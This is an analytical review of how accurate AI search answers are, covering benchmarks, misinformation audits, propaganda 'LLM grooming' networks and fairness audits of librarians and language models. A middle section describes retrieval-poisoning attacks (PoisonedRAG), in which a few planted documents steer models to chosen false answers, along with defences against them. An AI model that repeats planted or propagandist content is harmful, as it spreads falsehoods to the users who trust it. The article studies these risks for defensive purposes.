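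A search tool barely improved Mistral Small's accuracy on the news questions, from 39% to 42%. The model searched on only 20% of them. It got 38 of those 39 questions right, but it often chose "not enough information" without searching. GPT-5 mini and Grok 4 Fast searched on more than 90% of the news questions, but their prompts differed. Mistral and Grok were told to search only for current or obscure facts, while GPT-5 mini did not receive this instruction because of a programming error.

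The test by Xie and colleagues also fits the explanation. It used models from 2024 and 2025 and drew mostly on Wikipedia. On answerable questions, the models that scored lower without search gained more from it. The small Llama-3.2-3B rose from 43.3% to 64.2% with search, while the larger o4-mini rose from 62.5% to 73.2%.

The averages make the harm from search look more widespread than it was. The rate at which models correctly declined unanswerable questions fell by about seven points, but more than half of that fall came from one small model, Hermes3-3B, which dropped from 60.8% to 27.5%. The other eight models fell by about 2.5 points on average.

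Search can also worsen estimates that a model would otherwise have got nearly right. *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs* (2026) compared numerical estimates by four models with and without search, on topics such as pay, personality and health. Estimates with search were closer to the true value in only 39.8% of the comparisons. The median error rose by 140% for Claude Sonnet and by 77% for Gemini Pro. Only GPT-5.2, the weakest of the four at the low reasoning setting used, improved. Its median error fell from 5.5 to 2.6, though that change could be due to chance.

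This preliminary experiment used 25 questions per dataset. One possible reason for the result is source divergence, since a search for a population average may find a figure for a different group or year.

Models learn some facts from training better than others. OpenAI tested GPT-5's reasoning version on FActScore, which asks for short biographies, and measured a hallucination rate of 3.7% without browsing and 1.0% with it. Search removed nearly three-quarters of the errors, although the drop was only 2.7 percentage points. Most of the people in such a test probably appear in the training data, but a biography contains dates and job titles that the model may have seen only once or twice.

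Training knowledge explains most of these results, but the BBC and WildSEEK tests also differed in other ways. WildSEEK forced the models to search, while most of the BBC chatbots could choose whether to. WildSEEK's scores also count claims within long answers, so a model can get the central fact wrong and still score well on the details around it. A better test would ask the same current models both old and new questions, score all the answers the same way, and compare optional with forced search.

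### Medicine, law and scholarly sources

The evidence that specialist questions need search more than general ones is weaker than the argument for it, which is that specialist facts are obscure and the sources are good. In Bal and Puhan's biomedical test, answers written with retrieved passages scored far higher for relevance than answers written without them.

Relevance here means how directly an answer addresses the question, whether or not it is true. The comparison may also favour retrieval. If the model was still told to answer only from the documents when it had none, following that instruction would have meant declining every question, and refusals score badly for relevance. The experiment shows that this system depended on its documents, as its designers intended, but not how many of the medical questions GPT-4o mini, a 2024 model, could have answered correctly from memory.

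*Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs* found the opposite for numerical estimates. On questions drawn from NHANES, a large American health survey, search improved the estimate in only 25% of comparisons, the lowest rate of the four datasets. Search engines are good at finding pages about a health topic, but the survey average for a particular group may appear only in a data table that the search never opens. A tool connected directly to the survey's database might do much better.

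The answer to a legal question often depends on jurisdiction and date, and a real case on the right subject can be from the wrong court. Suzgun and colleagues cite earlier evaluations that found high rates of invented or unsupported claims in legal and medical use. WildSEEK included questions on both subjects and found no consistent gain from search, but its factuality scores combine all subjects, so a loss in one field could hide a gain in another.

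A model's overall ranking is not a safe guide to how well it performs in a specialist field. The Omniscience test covers law, health, business, software, science and the humanities. In a version from earlier in 2026, Artificial Analysis found that the top models in these six fields came from three companies. A law library choosing a research tool would therefore learn more from testing each one on a few dozen legal questions with known answers than from comparing overall scores.

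### The newest models

The October 2026 edition of the Omniscience test covers much newer models, but it measures recall, not the effect of search. Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, at 68%, and a net score of 46. It must therefore have answered about 22% of the questions wrong (68 − 46), and declined or got partly right about 10%.

Google's Gemini 4 Carbon had the highest net score, 54, with a hallucination rate of 11%. If *c* is the share it got right, then its share of wrong answers is 0.11 × (1 − *c*), and the net score gives

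*c* − 0.11 × (1 − *c*) = 0.54

so *c* is about 59%, and about 5% of its answers were wrong. Compared with Claude Fable 5.1, it got 9 fewer questions in every hundred right and 17 fewer wrong. A reference librarian would probably prefer Gemini's behaviour, since a declined question can go to a person, while a wrong answer may go unnoticed. A third model, Gemini 4 Argon, had a hallucination rate of only 4%, but its net score was no higher than 46, so it must have got fewer than half the questions right.

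These scores have improved quickly. In November 2025, Artificial Analysis (2025) reported that even the best models scored only slightly above zero. In the earlier 2026 version, Gemini 3.1 Pro led with 33. GPT-5.5 had the highest accuracy, at 57%, but its net score was only 20 because about 37% of its answers were wrong. The October edition removed questions that had become too easy, which lowered most models' scores, so comparing scores across editions understates the improvement.

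As models recall more, search should help less with settled facts, because there are fewer failures left to correct. Better recall doesn't help with events after training ends. The newest models in the paired tests above are GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. None of the tests includes a model from the Claude Fable 5.1 or Gemini 4 generation, so the small gains in WildSEEK may not hold for newer models.

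Accuracy on test questions also overstates accuracy in everyday use. OpenAI's 1.0% figure for biographies came from a fixed set of questions. In real ChatGPT conversations, also with browsing on, OpenAI found that 4.5% of claims by GPT-5's reasoning version were incorrect, and 4.8% of its responses contained at least one major incorrect claim. For the older GPT-4o, those figures were 12.9% and 20.6%. Both models are now out of date, but the comparison shows how much the choice of model can matter even with search on.

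### Summaries above search results

None of these figures shows how accurate Google's AI Overviews are. Suzgun and colleagues tested Gemini with carefully worded questions through Google's developer interface. An AI Overview often has to interpret a few typed words, and Google decides whether to show one.

The measured accuracy of Overviews depends heavily on the questions. Overviews made only one mistake in the 2025 test of national capitals by Kirsten and colleagues, but capitals are easy to look up. In January 2026 the *Guardian* reported misleading summaries about cancer, liver function tests and mental health, and Ceron and colleagues cite this report as an example of the risk. Serious errors did reach the public, but journalists look for failures, so these cases can't give an error rate. A useful estimate would need a random sample of real searches, a record of when no summary appeared,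 and subject experts to check the answers.

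## When search-based answers spread or correct misinformation

Searching gives a model newer information, but some of that information may be false. The risk is greatest on subjects the model learned little about in training, because its answers then depend mainly on the search results.

### How a false claim reaches an answer

Many false claims appear in search-based answers because of a *data void*, a subject on which few reliable pages exist. Suppose a blogger writes that a small city had 90,000 people in 1963 and that officials hid half of them from the census. No newspaper or historian has reason to discuss the claim, so a search for it returns the blog and little else. According to NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), a working paper by Morgan Wack of the University of Zurich found that AI tools are inaccurate more often when questionable sources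 are plentiful and reliable ones are scarce. Wack and other researchers also found that fact-checking articles can greatly improve a model's answers once they enter its training data.

Taiwanese politics seems to be a data void of this kind. In *Chinese State-Sponsored Content Dominates the Mandarin Media Ecosystem*, Lin and Blachez (2026) tested 11 chatbots on false claims that favoured China. The chatbots repeated 35% of those about Taiwan and 20% of those about the West. Lin and Blachez think this is because few international outlets cover local Taiwanese news, which leaves Chinese state media as the main source.

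A void is harder to notice when a network of websites carries the same story, because a search then returns several pages that appear to confirm one another. Lawfare, an American publication on law and national security, describes this pattern in stories from Storm-1516, a Russian disinformation operation. Fringe outlets repeated the same specific terms, and AI systems that summarised their pages reinforced the false stories.

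Language models now write some of these pages. In June 2024 NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, asked chatbots about 19 false stories from a Russian network of 167 websites with AI-generated content. According to a summary by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, 152 of the 570 responses contained explicit disinformation. Some of the sites had names like those of local American newspapers, such as the "Boston Times", and the chatbots treated them as real local newspapers. Two years later, Lin and Blachez saw Microsoft's Copilot cite AmigoNews.net for a false story about Taiwan. The French government agency that monitors foreign interference had linked that site to a group of 13 fake news sites run by Chinese state media employees.

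Someone can also add a document directly to the collection that a service searches. They need only permission to add files, not web traffic or a high search ranking. Hundreds of people may have that permission on a company's shared drive or in an open university repository.

### Planted documents and defences

*PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng and colleagues, 2024) measured the harm a few planted documents can do. The researchers added five false texts per target question to collections of millions of texts, and the models then gave the answer they had chosen about 90% of the time. The size of the collections gave little protection, because a search passes only a few relevant passages to the model, however many irrelevant documents the collection contains.

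This experiment was close to a worst case because the researchers chose the questions in advance, wrote each text to match one of them, and put it directly into the collection. On the open web, a planted page also has to outrank other pages, and nobody can predict exactly what people will ask. Simple defences such as rewording the question, screening for unnatural text and removing duplicates gave little protection in the experiment. Retrieving more passages weakened the attack but didn't stop it.

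Requiring agreement among sources works better. In *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption*, Xiang, Wu and colleagues (2024) had the model answer from each passage separately and combined the answers, so that a planted passage could not change how the model read the others. For some questions, they could prove that the answer would stay correct whatever a small number of planted passages contained. The protection fails when planted passages outnumber genuine ones, as they easily can in a data void. The method also doesn't suit questions that need facts from two documents, such as the one about the 1963 population estimate.

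Agreement between sources only counts as evidence if they are independent. Suppose a search returns eight pages, five giving a city's 1960 population as 90,000 and three giving 40,000. Counting each page as one vote gives 90,000. But if all five pages copied one blog and the other three drew separately on census records, counting each origin as one vote gives 40,000, by three to one.

A service can also give more weight to sources with a good record. In *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Estimation of Source Reliability*, Hwang, Park and colleagues (2024) estimated each source's reliability by comparing its answers with those of other sources over many questions. They then used the estimates in a weighted vote. With this method, people don't have to rate every source, but a large group of sites that copy one another could presumably earn high ratings because their answers agree.

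Many companies rely on lists of sites to exclude. Mistral, a French AI company, told NewsGuard that it blacklists untrustworthy domains. But its chatbot cited Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency, when it said in Mandarin that millions of Taiwanese had signed a petition to impeach their president. A blacklist can't include a site that someone registered yesterday. It is also hard to decide whether to blacklist a state news agency, which is a proper source for its government's announcements but a poor one for events in a rival country.

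Provenance records show who published or added a document, when, and what it copied. Software can use them to recognise five copies of one blog as a single source, and a collection's manager can use them to remove everything one account added. The records can't establish whether a document is true.

### The Pravda network

The best-known suspected case of planted content on the web is the Pravda network, also called Portal Kombat. The Alliance for Securing Democracy's *Russia exploits AI training data to spread propaganda via chatbots* describes a network of about 150 websites that published over 3.6 million articles in 2024. The sites mostly republish Russian state media, pro-Kremlin influencers and official statements. In Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025), NewsGuard says the network's purpose is to influence chatbots rather than human readers. The American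 Sunlight Project, a group that studies disinformation, calls this "LLM grooming".

In March 2025 NewsGuard reported that ten leading chatbots had repeated the Pravda network's false narratives about a third of the time. That figure is a poor measure of the network's influence, because its sites copy other outlets and a chatbot that repeats one of their stories may have found it at the original outlet. Only 56 of the 450 responses in the audit, about one in eight, linked to a Pravda article. NewsGuard had also chosen claims that it knew the network was spreading.

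Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids*, found a much smaller effect. They tested ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok from Manchester and Bern with 13 prompts about Kremlin-linked claims. About 5% of the responses repeated disinformation, and 8% referred to Kremlin-linked disinformation sites, usually with a warning that the claim was unverified or disputed.

They argue that data voids explain these references better than manipulation does. If volume alone could sway chatbots, Pravda sites should also turn up in answers about well-covered stories. Their appendix, *References to Pravda domains by prompt type*, lists no such references for one of NewsGuard's questions, whether Ukraine's president had banned the social network Truth Social. The University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2025) published an informal retest in November with a similar result. ChatGPT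 and Copilot called that story false and linked to fact-checkers.

The two explanations are partly compatible, since a propagandist can fill a void on purpose, but they suggest different remedies. If voids are the main problem, publishing a reliable page on a neglected subject should help more than filtering out millions of articles that rarely appear in answers. Alyukov and colleagues call their study small-scale, and 13 prompts can't cover every subject on which the network might succeed.

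Neither audit can show whether the articles have changed what models learn in training, because a chatbot with web search could have found the same claims online. The articles can also reach a model indirectly. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* (2025) reports that Wikipedia pages and the user-written Community Notes on X cite the network's sites. Chatbots have not entirely stopped using such material. In July, Euronews' *AI chatbots citing Russian propaganda from EU-sanctioned outlet* (2026) reported new cases.

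### Four audits with different questions

Audits of chatbots have found failure rates from about a tenth to more than half, partly because they measure different things. The BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters, led a large study of news answers, described in the EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025). NewsGuard has repeated its tests since 2024, and its most widely quoted result appears in *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025). NPR, the American public radio network, worked with NewsGuard on a test in July 2026 and published it in August. Liu, Feng and colleagues tested Chinese services in *Evaluating Reliability Asymmetries in Chinese Factual Search and AI Answers* (2026).

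| Audit | Who chose the questions | What counted as a failure | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| EBU and BBC | The two organisations, from real audience searches | A fault that a journalist judged significant | An earlier BBC test, for the BBC's questions only |
| NewsGuard | NewsGuard's analysts, from false claims in circulation | Repeating the claim and, in some editions, declining to answer | Earlier editions, with other claims |
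| NPR | NPR and NewsGuard, from 15 false stories spread by Russia, China and Iran | Not challenging the story at all | First page of links from four search engines |
| Liu, Feng and colleagues | A language model, which filtered real Chinese searches | A wrong "yes" or "no" and, on one measure, no clear answer | Search engines, models without search, and summaries |

### Ordinary news questions

In May and June 2025, 22 broadcasters in 18 countries asked the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity 30 core questions in 14 languages. Their journalists rated 2,709 answers without being told which assistant produced each one. They found at least one significant issue in 45% of the answers. The most common were poor sourcing (31%), inaccuracy (20%) and missing context (14%).

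An answer can count toward the 45% figure for lacking a usable link even if everything in it is true, so the figure is not an error rate, though it is often quoted as one. The 20% figure is closer to a rate of misinformation, although it also includes misquotations. Gemini raised the overall figure a great deal, with significant issues in 76% of its answers, mostly over sourcing, compared with about 34% for the other three assistants together. All four had significant accuracy issues in between 18% and 22% of their answers.

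Most of the inaccuracies that the EBU describes are unrelated to propaganda. Several assistants named Francis as the current Pope, though he had died the month before, and Copilot relied on a 2006 BBC article to report that a bird flu vaccine trial was under way. Asked in French whether Elon Musk had made a Nazi salute, Gemini quoted a satirical radio segment as evidence. Gemini also treated a true story as false. When a Finnish broadcaster asked why NASA astronauts had been stuck in space, Gemini replied that none had been and suggested that the user was thinking of a science fiction film. Two astronauts had spent nine months on the space station instead of the planned eight days.

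The organisers chose the questions without regard to difficulty, but each prompt told the assistant to use the broadcaster's own material where possible. Few people would give that instruction, and it may have caused some of the errors. The EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants Toolkit* (2025), a guide to the faults that the journalists found, has an example from Georgia. Perplexity found nothing about Musk's gesture on the broadcaster's website and concluded that, according to the broadcaster, the gesture had not happened.

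The study also lacks a baseline, because nobody applied the same standards to search results or to summaries by human writers. In addition, the journalists worked for organisations whose material the assistants were using. A later audit by the company Forum AI, which put over 3,100 questions to four chatbots, shows how much the definition of failure matters. According to Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026), nearly 36% of answers about elections contained a factual error, but 90% failed on accuracy, bias or choice of sources.

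The only comparison over time comes from the BBC's own questions. Between December 2024 and mid-2025, the share of answers with a significant issue fell from 51% to 37%, too large a change to be chance. The share with significant inaccuracies fell from 31% to 25%, which could be chance. The BBC had switched from paid to free versions of some products, so these figures may understate the improvement. Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026) reports that the EBU was still citing the 2025 figures in July 2026. Those figures come from products that ran on GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, both now well out of date.

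### NewsGuard's repeated tests

NewsGuard normally tests ten false claims with three prompts each. One asks about the claim neutrally, one assumes it is true, and one imitates a person who wants help spreading it. The headline result of August 2025 was that chatbots now repeated false claims 35% of the time, up from 18% a year earlier. The full figures give a more mixed picture:

| Response | August 2024 | August 2025 |
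|---|---|---|
| Repeated the false claim | 18% | 35% |
| Declined to answer | 31% | 0% |
| Corrected the claim | 51% | 65% |

The last row is the remainder after subtracting the other two. Chatbots gave more false answers and more correct ones because they had stopped declining to answer. NewsGuard attributes the change to web search, which also brings in unreliable pages. The net score (corrections minus false answers) hardly changed, falling from 33 in 2024 to 30 in 2025.

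A comparison of two single months is also unreliable. According to NewsGuard's *AI False Claim Monitor* (2025), the failure rate, which includes declined questions, was 40% in June 2025, 25% in July and 35% in August. Chatbots can't have changed that much in two months, so the swings probably come mostly from the choice of ten claims. In NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026), the rate of repeated false claims for January was just over 28%.

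In their July 2026 audit, Lin and Blachez reported results only for ordinary prompts and left out those that imitate propagandists. Eleven chatbots repeated pro-China false claims 24% of the time in English and 33% in Mandarin. With 220 answers in each language, the gap is about 20 answers. The rates for single chatbots are much less certain. Meta AI was described as 2.5 times as likely to repeat a falsehood in Mandarin as in English, but it did so in five of 20 answers in Mandarin and two of 20 in English. The published list of products also includes Grok-2 and Gemini 2.0, which were old models by then.

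Counting declined questions as failures can change what a result means. Lin and Blachez (2026), in *As Chinese AI Models Gain Popularity in the West*, report that seven Chinese chatbots failed to debunk pro-China claims 53% of the time, compared with 24% for ten Western ones. The main reason was that the Chinese chatbots often declined to discuss subjects that Beijing considers sensitive. Declining leaves users without a correction, which is a real loss but not the same as giving them a falsehood.

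NewsGuard sells reliability ratings and data on false claims, so it has a commercial interest in the problem it measures. It also keeps its full set of claims private, which stops AI companies from training on the test but makes the results hard for outsiders to check.

### Chatbots, search engines and summaries

NPR's test is unusual because it includes ordinary search results as a baseline. NPR and NewsGuard wrote two questions about each of 15 false stories, one neutral and one that assumed the story was true. NewsGuard put all 30 questions to six chatbots with web access, and NPR collected the links and AI summaries from search engines.

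The chatbots clearly corrected the false story about three-quarters of the time. One question was why Ukraine had bombed a historic monastery that Russia had in fact shelled. All six chatbots and Google's AI Overview rejected the premise, and Gemini traced the story to a Russian disinformation campaign.

NPR counted only complete failures when it compared chatbots and AI summaries with search engines. A chatbot or summary failed if it never challenged the story. A search engine failed if the only relevant links on its first page repeated the story uncritically. Chatbots failed less often than search engines by this standard, and AI summaries failed more often. The standard favors search engines, since one good link among several bad ones counts as a success even if the user never clicks it. The chatbots' lead is therefore more convincing, but the summaries may have done worse partly because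 of the standard.

Google's AI summaries corrected the false stories most of the time, Bing's mostly failed to, and DuckDuckGo's came in between. Google showed a summary for 27 of the 30 questions and Bing for fewer than half, so Bing's result is based on at most 14 summaries. After NPR shared the failed questions with Microsoft, Bing stopped showing summaries for them. This removes the faulty summaries but doesn't necessarily improve the answers to similar questions.

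AI answers cited state-controlled and state-aligned media at about the same rate as search engines linked to them, so avoiding propaganda sites doesn't seem to explain the chatbots' better results. A chatbot can cite such a site and also explain why it is suspect. When asked how many people had signed the petition in Taiwan, ChatGPT replied that the numbers seemed to come from Chinese state media and not from audited data. Such sources may still do harm, since they appeared more often when Claude failed than when it succeeded, although a data void could explain both the sources and the failures.

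Some answers mixed true and false statements. Meta AI attributed a false story about Ukrainian soldiers staying illegally in France to the magazine *Le Point*, which had never published it. It added in the sixth paragraph of its answer that it could find no official confirmation. NPR did not count such answers as corrections. Google objected that many of the responses coded as failures gave useful context and links, and that the questions were rare and unlike normal use.

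### When the correct answer is "no"

Liu, Feng and colleagues used a language model to pick out 12,165 factual yes-or-no questions from a large log of real Chinese search queries. More than half were about health. The model took the correct answer to each question from a passage that human annotators had already marked as answering the query. The answer was "yes" for 8,385 questions and "no" for 3,780. Between January and March 2026, the researchers tested three search engines, their AI summaries, and three language models without search.

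When the systems gave a clear answer, they were right between 73% and 79% of the time. That is less impressive than it looks, because a system that always answered "yes" would have scored 69%. All nine did worse when the correct answer was "no":

| Type of system | Correct when the answer was "yes" | Correct when the answer was "no" |
|---|---|---|
| Search engines | Over 88% | 32–45% |
| AI summaries | Over 82% | Under 60% |
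| Models without search | Over 77% | Under 65% |

The figures for search engines assume a user who reads down the results and accepts the first clear answer. A more careful user, who went with the majority of the first three clear answers, did hardly any better on the "no" questions. The researchers suggest that pages supporting a claim are easier to find than pages contradicting it. Someone who asks whether a food cures an illness will find pages by people who think so, while doctors may never have considered the idea. Models without search show a weaker form of this bias, perhaps because their answers tend to match what the user seems to believe.

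In the Chinese study, the summaries handled false claims better than search engines did, the reverse of NPR's result. Part of the difference comes from assumptions about how people search. NPR's search user benefits from one good link anywhere on the page, while the Chinese study's user stops at the first clear answer. The products, languages and subjects also differed.

Errors in the answer key may exaggerate the gap in accuracy between "yes" and "no" questions. For example, if the true answer is "yes" for 70 out of 100 questions and "no" for 30, and the key is wrong for one in ten of each, the key lists 34 questions as "no", but only 27 of those are correct. A perfect system would then score 27 ÷ 34, or 79%, on the questions listed as "no" and 63 ÷ 66, or 95%, on the rest. Errors on this scale could explain much of the gap for the models without search, but not the gap of more than 40 points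 for search engines.

The systems also differed in how often they gave a clear answer. Alibaba's Qwen-Max did so for only 43% of the questions, so it was wrong on only 9% of all the questions. Baidu's search engine gave a clear answer to nearly all its questions and was wrong on 24%, while Baidu's AI summary was wrong on 21%. Someone worried mainly about misinformation might prefer Qwen-Max, although it left more than half the questions without a clear answer.

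### Why these tests can't give an everyday error rate

Google's complaint that NPR's questions were rare is fair, and it applies equally to NewsGuard's tests. Let *s* be the share of everyday questions that concern a circulating falsehood, *f* the failure rate on those questions, and *e* the failure rate on everything else. Then

everyday error rate = *s* × *f* + (1 − *s*) × *e*

An audit that uses only false claims estimates how often chatbots fail on questions about such claims. Suppose one everyday question in 1,000 concerns a false claim, and chatbots fail on 25% of those questions and 2% of the rest. Their overall failure rate would be 2.02%. If the failure rate on false claims doubled to 50%, the overall rate would rise only to 2.05%. Yet even at the 25% rate, a service that answered a billion questions a day would give 250,000 false answers a day about circulating falsehoods. The one-in-1,000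 share and the 2% failure rate are invented here, and the audits provide no way to estimate them.

The value of *f* also depends on which claims the testers pick. A chatbot with search can handle claims that fact-checkers have already debunked more easily than claims nobody has noticed, and testers can only use claims they have noticed. If every claim in the test is false, a chatbot could also get a perfect score by calling everything false. Gemini's answer about the astronauts would have looked like healthy scepticism in such a test.

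The EBU's questions are closer to ordinary use, but they can't show how often answers go wrong in everyday use either. They are all about news, and each counts equally however many people asked it. Excluding sourcing problems, journalists found significant issues in 48% of the answers on whether Donald Trump was starting a trade war and in 9% of those on how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup. A different mix of questions could have produced a very different overall rate. Tests with difficult questions are more useful for comparing services on the same day, or for finding a weakness that a company can fix.

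### What readers come to believe

How much harm a false answer does depends on whether anyone believes it. The EBU cites BBC research in which just over a third of UK adults said they completely trusted AI to summarise information accurately. Surveys like this record stated trust, while experiments can measure how an answer changes people's beliefs.

*Durably Reducing Conspiracy Beliefs through Dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024) provides evidence that AI can correct misinformation. The researchers asked 2,190 Americans who believed a conspiracy theory to describe it and give their reasons. Some then discussed it with GPT-4 Turbo over three rounds, while others discussed an unrelated subject. Belief in the theory fell by about 20% on average in the first group, and the effect lasted at least two months. A professional fact-checker judged 127 of 128 sampled claims by the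 model true and one misleading. However, the researchers had told the model to argue against the theory, which an ordinary search service would not necessarily do.

*Conversational AI Increases Political Knowledge as Effectively as Self-Directed Internet Search* (Luettgau et al., 2025) reports a comparison closer to everyday use. In randomised trials with 2,858 people, some researched political issues with a chatbot and others searched the internet themselves. Both groups came to believe more true statements and fewer false ones, to about the same extent.

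Ordinary search is not always a reliable standard for comparison, though. In *Online Searches to Evaluate Misinformation Can Increase Its Perceived Veracity*, Aslett and colleagues (2024) asked people to judge news articles and encouraged some of them to search online first. Searching made people more likely to believe the false articles, mainly when the search engine returned low-quality pages. This doesn't conflict with the results of Luettgau and colleagues, because the political issues in their trials had plenty of good coverage, while a new false story often has none.

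AI answers can mislead people when they are wrong or unsure. DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2024), in *Fact-Checking Information from Large Language Models Can Decrease Headline Discernment*, showed people political headlines with fact-checks by ChatGPT. The model correctly identified 90% of the false headlines, but on average its fact-checks did not help people tell true headlines from false ones. People believed true headlines less when ChatGPT had wrongly called them false, and believed false ones more when it had said it was unsure. Fact-checks written by humans did help. ChatGPT has improved greatly since then, so wrong labels should now be rarer, but people may still react to them in the same way.

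A persuasive explanation makes a wrong answer more harmful. In an experiment with 1,192 people, Danry and colleagues (2024) compared AI systems that only labelled headlines true or false with systems that also gave reasons. Misleading explanations increased belief in false headlines more than wrong labels alone did. Search-based services nearly always give reasons. They usually add links too, but few readers open them.

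Warnings about doubtful details can help people notice errors in an AI's answer. Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues (2023), in *Comparing Traditional and LLM-Based Search for Consumer Choice*, had people research cars with either a conventional search engine or a language model. Those using the language model finished faster and did about as well on routine questions, but they often accepted its answer when it was wrong. In a second experiment, the researchers coloured parts of the answer according to the model's confidence. People then caught many more of the errors and took hardly any longer.

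## Unequal answers for different users and groups

Two people can ask a reference service the same question and get help of different quality. If a man and a woman both ask for a city's population in 1963, and only the man's answer comes with the census tables, the service has treated the woman worse. A service can also treat both users equally but be unfair to immigrants, for example if both ask why crime rose in the city during the 1960s and it tells them, without evidence, that immigrants caused it.

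Unequal service and biased content need different tests, and a service can pass one test but fail the other. Researchers test for unequal service by keeping the question the same and changing who seems to be asking it. They test for biased content by changing the people the question is about.

### How librarians treat different names

Researchers tested librarians for unequal service long before they tested chatbots. In autumn 2005, Pnina Shachaf and Sarah Horowitz emailed questions to 23 North American research libraries once a week for six weeks, signing with a different name each week: Mary Anderson, Moshe Cohen, Latoya Johnson, Ahmed Ibrahim, Rosa Manuz or Chang Su. In *Are virtual reference services color blind?* (2006), they concluded that librarians served African Americans and Arabs worse than the other groups.

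*Beneath the Wires* (2006), the researchers' conference paper on what seems to be the same experiment, reports less clear-cut numbers. Ahmed waited an average of 3.6 days for a reply and Latoya 3.4, compared with 0.4 for Moshe. Mary received ten messages that answered her questions, Latoya six and Ahmed five. Only the difference in waiting time was statistically significant, and a few replies that arrived after a month raised Ahmed's average. The researchers also sent Latoya's and Mary's emails at weekends. They used each name in a different week, so a busy week at the libraries would have looked like discrimination.

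A larger study by the same team did not confirm the result. *Service Equality in Virtual Reference* (Shachaf, Oltmann and Horowitz, 2008) analysed 676 emails, including the original 138. For the new emails to academic libraries, the researchers mixed the names within each week. They found no significant difference between names in speed, completeness or accuracy. Public libraries ignored 94 of 352 emails, and the ignored emails were split almost evenly among the four names used there. Academic librarians did use Chang Su's first name less often than other people's, perhaps because they were unsure which of the two names was the first name. Only 16% of the invited academic libraries and 23% of the invited public libraries took part, and volunteers may give better service than the rest.

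In 2021, S. Hamer published a similar audit of 24 academic libraries in England, using six female names. Goldstein (2022) reviews it in *Uneven Adherence to Professional Guidelines and Potential Ethnic Bias in Service Provision*. Ebunoluwa Nweke, the Black African name, was the least likely to get a reply or an answer. Zhao Jinghua, the North Asian name, got the best service overall, although librarians often addressed her incorrectly. Goldstein considers the claim of ethnic bias premature because 158 replies across six names are too few to distinguish bias from ordinary variation.

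The largest and most reassuring of these audits is *Gender and racial bias in email reference services* (Vladoiu, Fichman and Liu, 2023). The researchers sent 1,960 emails to 505 American academic and public libraries, using names that suggested a Black or white man or woman. The libraries gave equitable service overall. The differences that did appear favoured the white woman in both kinds of library and the Black man in academic libraries.

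Later papers disagree about what this study found. Wang and colleagues, whose test of language models comes next, write that an African name received the least helpful service and an East Asian name the most comprehensive. But that was Hamer's result, and the American study had no East Asian profile. Wang, Clark and Peña (2026), two of whom were on the 2025 team, describe the study correctly in their follow-up, *Equitable Intelligence in Practice*.

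Sample size may explain much of the difference between the audits. Hamer sent 24 emails under each name. If librarians answered half of everyone's emails, chance alone could easily produce a gap of 28 percentage points between two names:

1.96 × √(2 × 0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 24) ≈ 0.28

If the researchers divided the 1,960 emails equally, each profile had about 490, and the same formula gives about 6 points. An audit of that size could still miss a small bias, but it would probably have detected gaps as large as those the smaller audits suggested.

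### Guessing the patron from the reply

Wang and colleagues adapted these audits to language models. Their method, the Fairness Evaluation Protocol, has six steps:

1. The researchers wrote emails from three templates. These asked about a library's special collection, the origin of a university sports team's name, and a city's population in 1963 and 1993. They filled in the details from 30 American research institutions.
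2. They signed each email with an invented name. The first name suggested a sex and the surname suggested one of six racial or ethnic groups. A line at the end gave the sender's role: undergraduate, graduate student, faculty, staff, alumni or outside user.
3. They told each model that it was a helpful, respectful and honest librarian at a particular institution, and collected one reply to each email. They did this in five batches of 500, which gave 2,500 replies per model. Gemini 2.5 Pro had 1,976 usable replies.
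4. They removed titles such as "Mr." and "Ms." and converted each reply into a list of word weights. A word has a high weight if it is frequent in that reply and rare in the others.
5. They trained three kinds of classifier to guess the sender's group from the weights, using four batches for training and the fifth for testing, and repeated this until every batch had served as the test.
6. They compared the guesses with chance, which is 50% for two sexes and 16.7% for six racial groups or six roles. Where a classifier beat chance, they looked for the words that had helped it.

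If a model's choice of words doesn't depend on who is asking, the classifier should do no better than chance. The table gives the highest accuracy among the three classifiers.

| Model | Race or ethnicity (chance 16.7%) | Sex (chance 50%) | Role (chance 16.7%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1 8B | 18.6% | 55.0% | 27.7% |
| Ministral 8B | 18.0% | 51.4% | 23.6% |
| Gemma-2 9B | 17.8% | 51.7% | 30.5% |
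| GPT-4o | 16.4% | 50.7% | 29.6% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 19.0% | 50.7% | 54.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 16.9% | 51.9% | 42.1% |

For race and sex, only Llama's results were statistically significant. Claude's 19.0% was higher than Llama's 18.6%, but it must have varied more between batches. No single word accounted for Llama's result on race. Its result on sex was due to the word "dear", which appeared in 66.2% of its replies to women and 48.4% of those to men.

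Wang and colleagues write that the presence of "dear" makes a reply roughly 2,700 times as likely to be addressed to a woman, but the two raw percentages imply odds only about twice as high. The larger figure comes from a regression coefficient for one full unit of word weight, and a single "dear" in a long reply has a much smaller weight.

The same percentages show that the test can miss real differences. Someone who guessed "woman" whenever a reply contained "dear", and "man" otherwise, would be right about 59% of the time:

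(66.2% + 51.6%) ÷ 2 = 58.9%

All three classifiers did worse than this one-word rule, and two did not do significantly better than chance. A classifier can therefore score near 50% even when there is an 18-point difference in how a model greets men and women. A greeting matters little, but the protocol could presumably miss an equally large difference in something more important.

### Different replies for different roles

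All six models changed their wording according to the sender's role. They used "research" more often with faculty and outside users than with undergraduates, and used "access" most often with undergraduates. GPT-4o began with "dear" more often for graduate students and faculty, and less often for staff and outside users. Wang and colleagues regard these changes as normal professional adjustment, like a librarian speaking more formally to a stranger.

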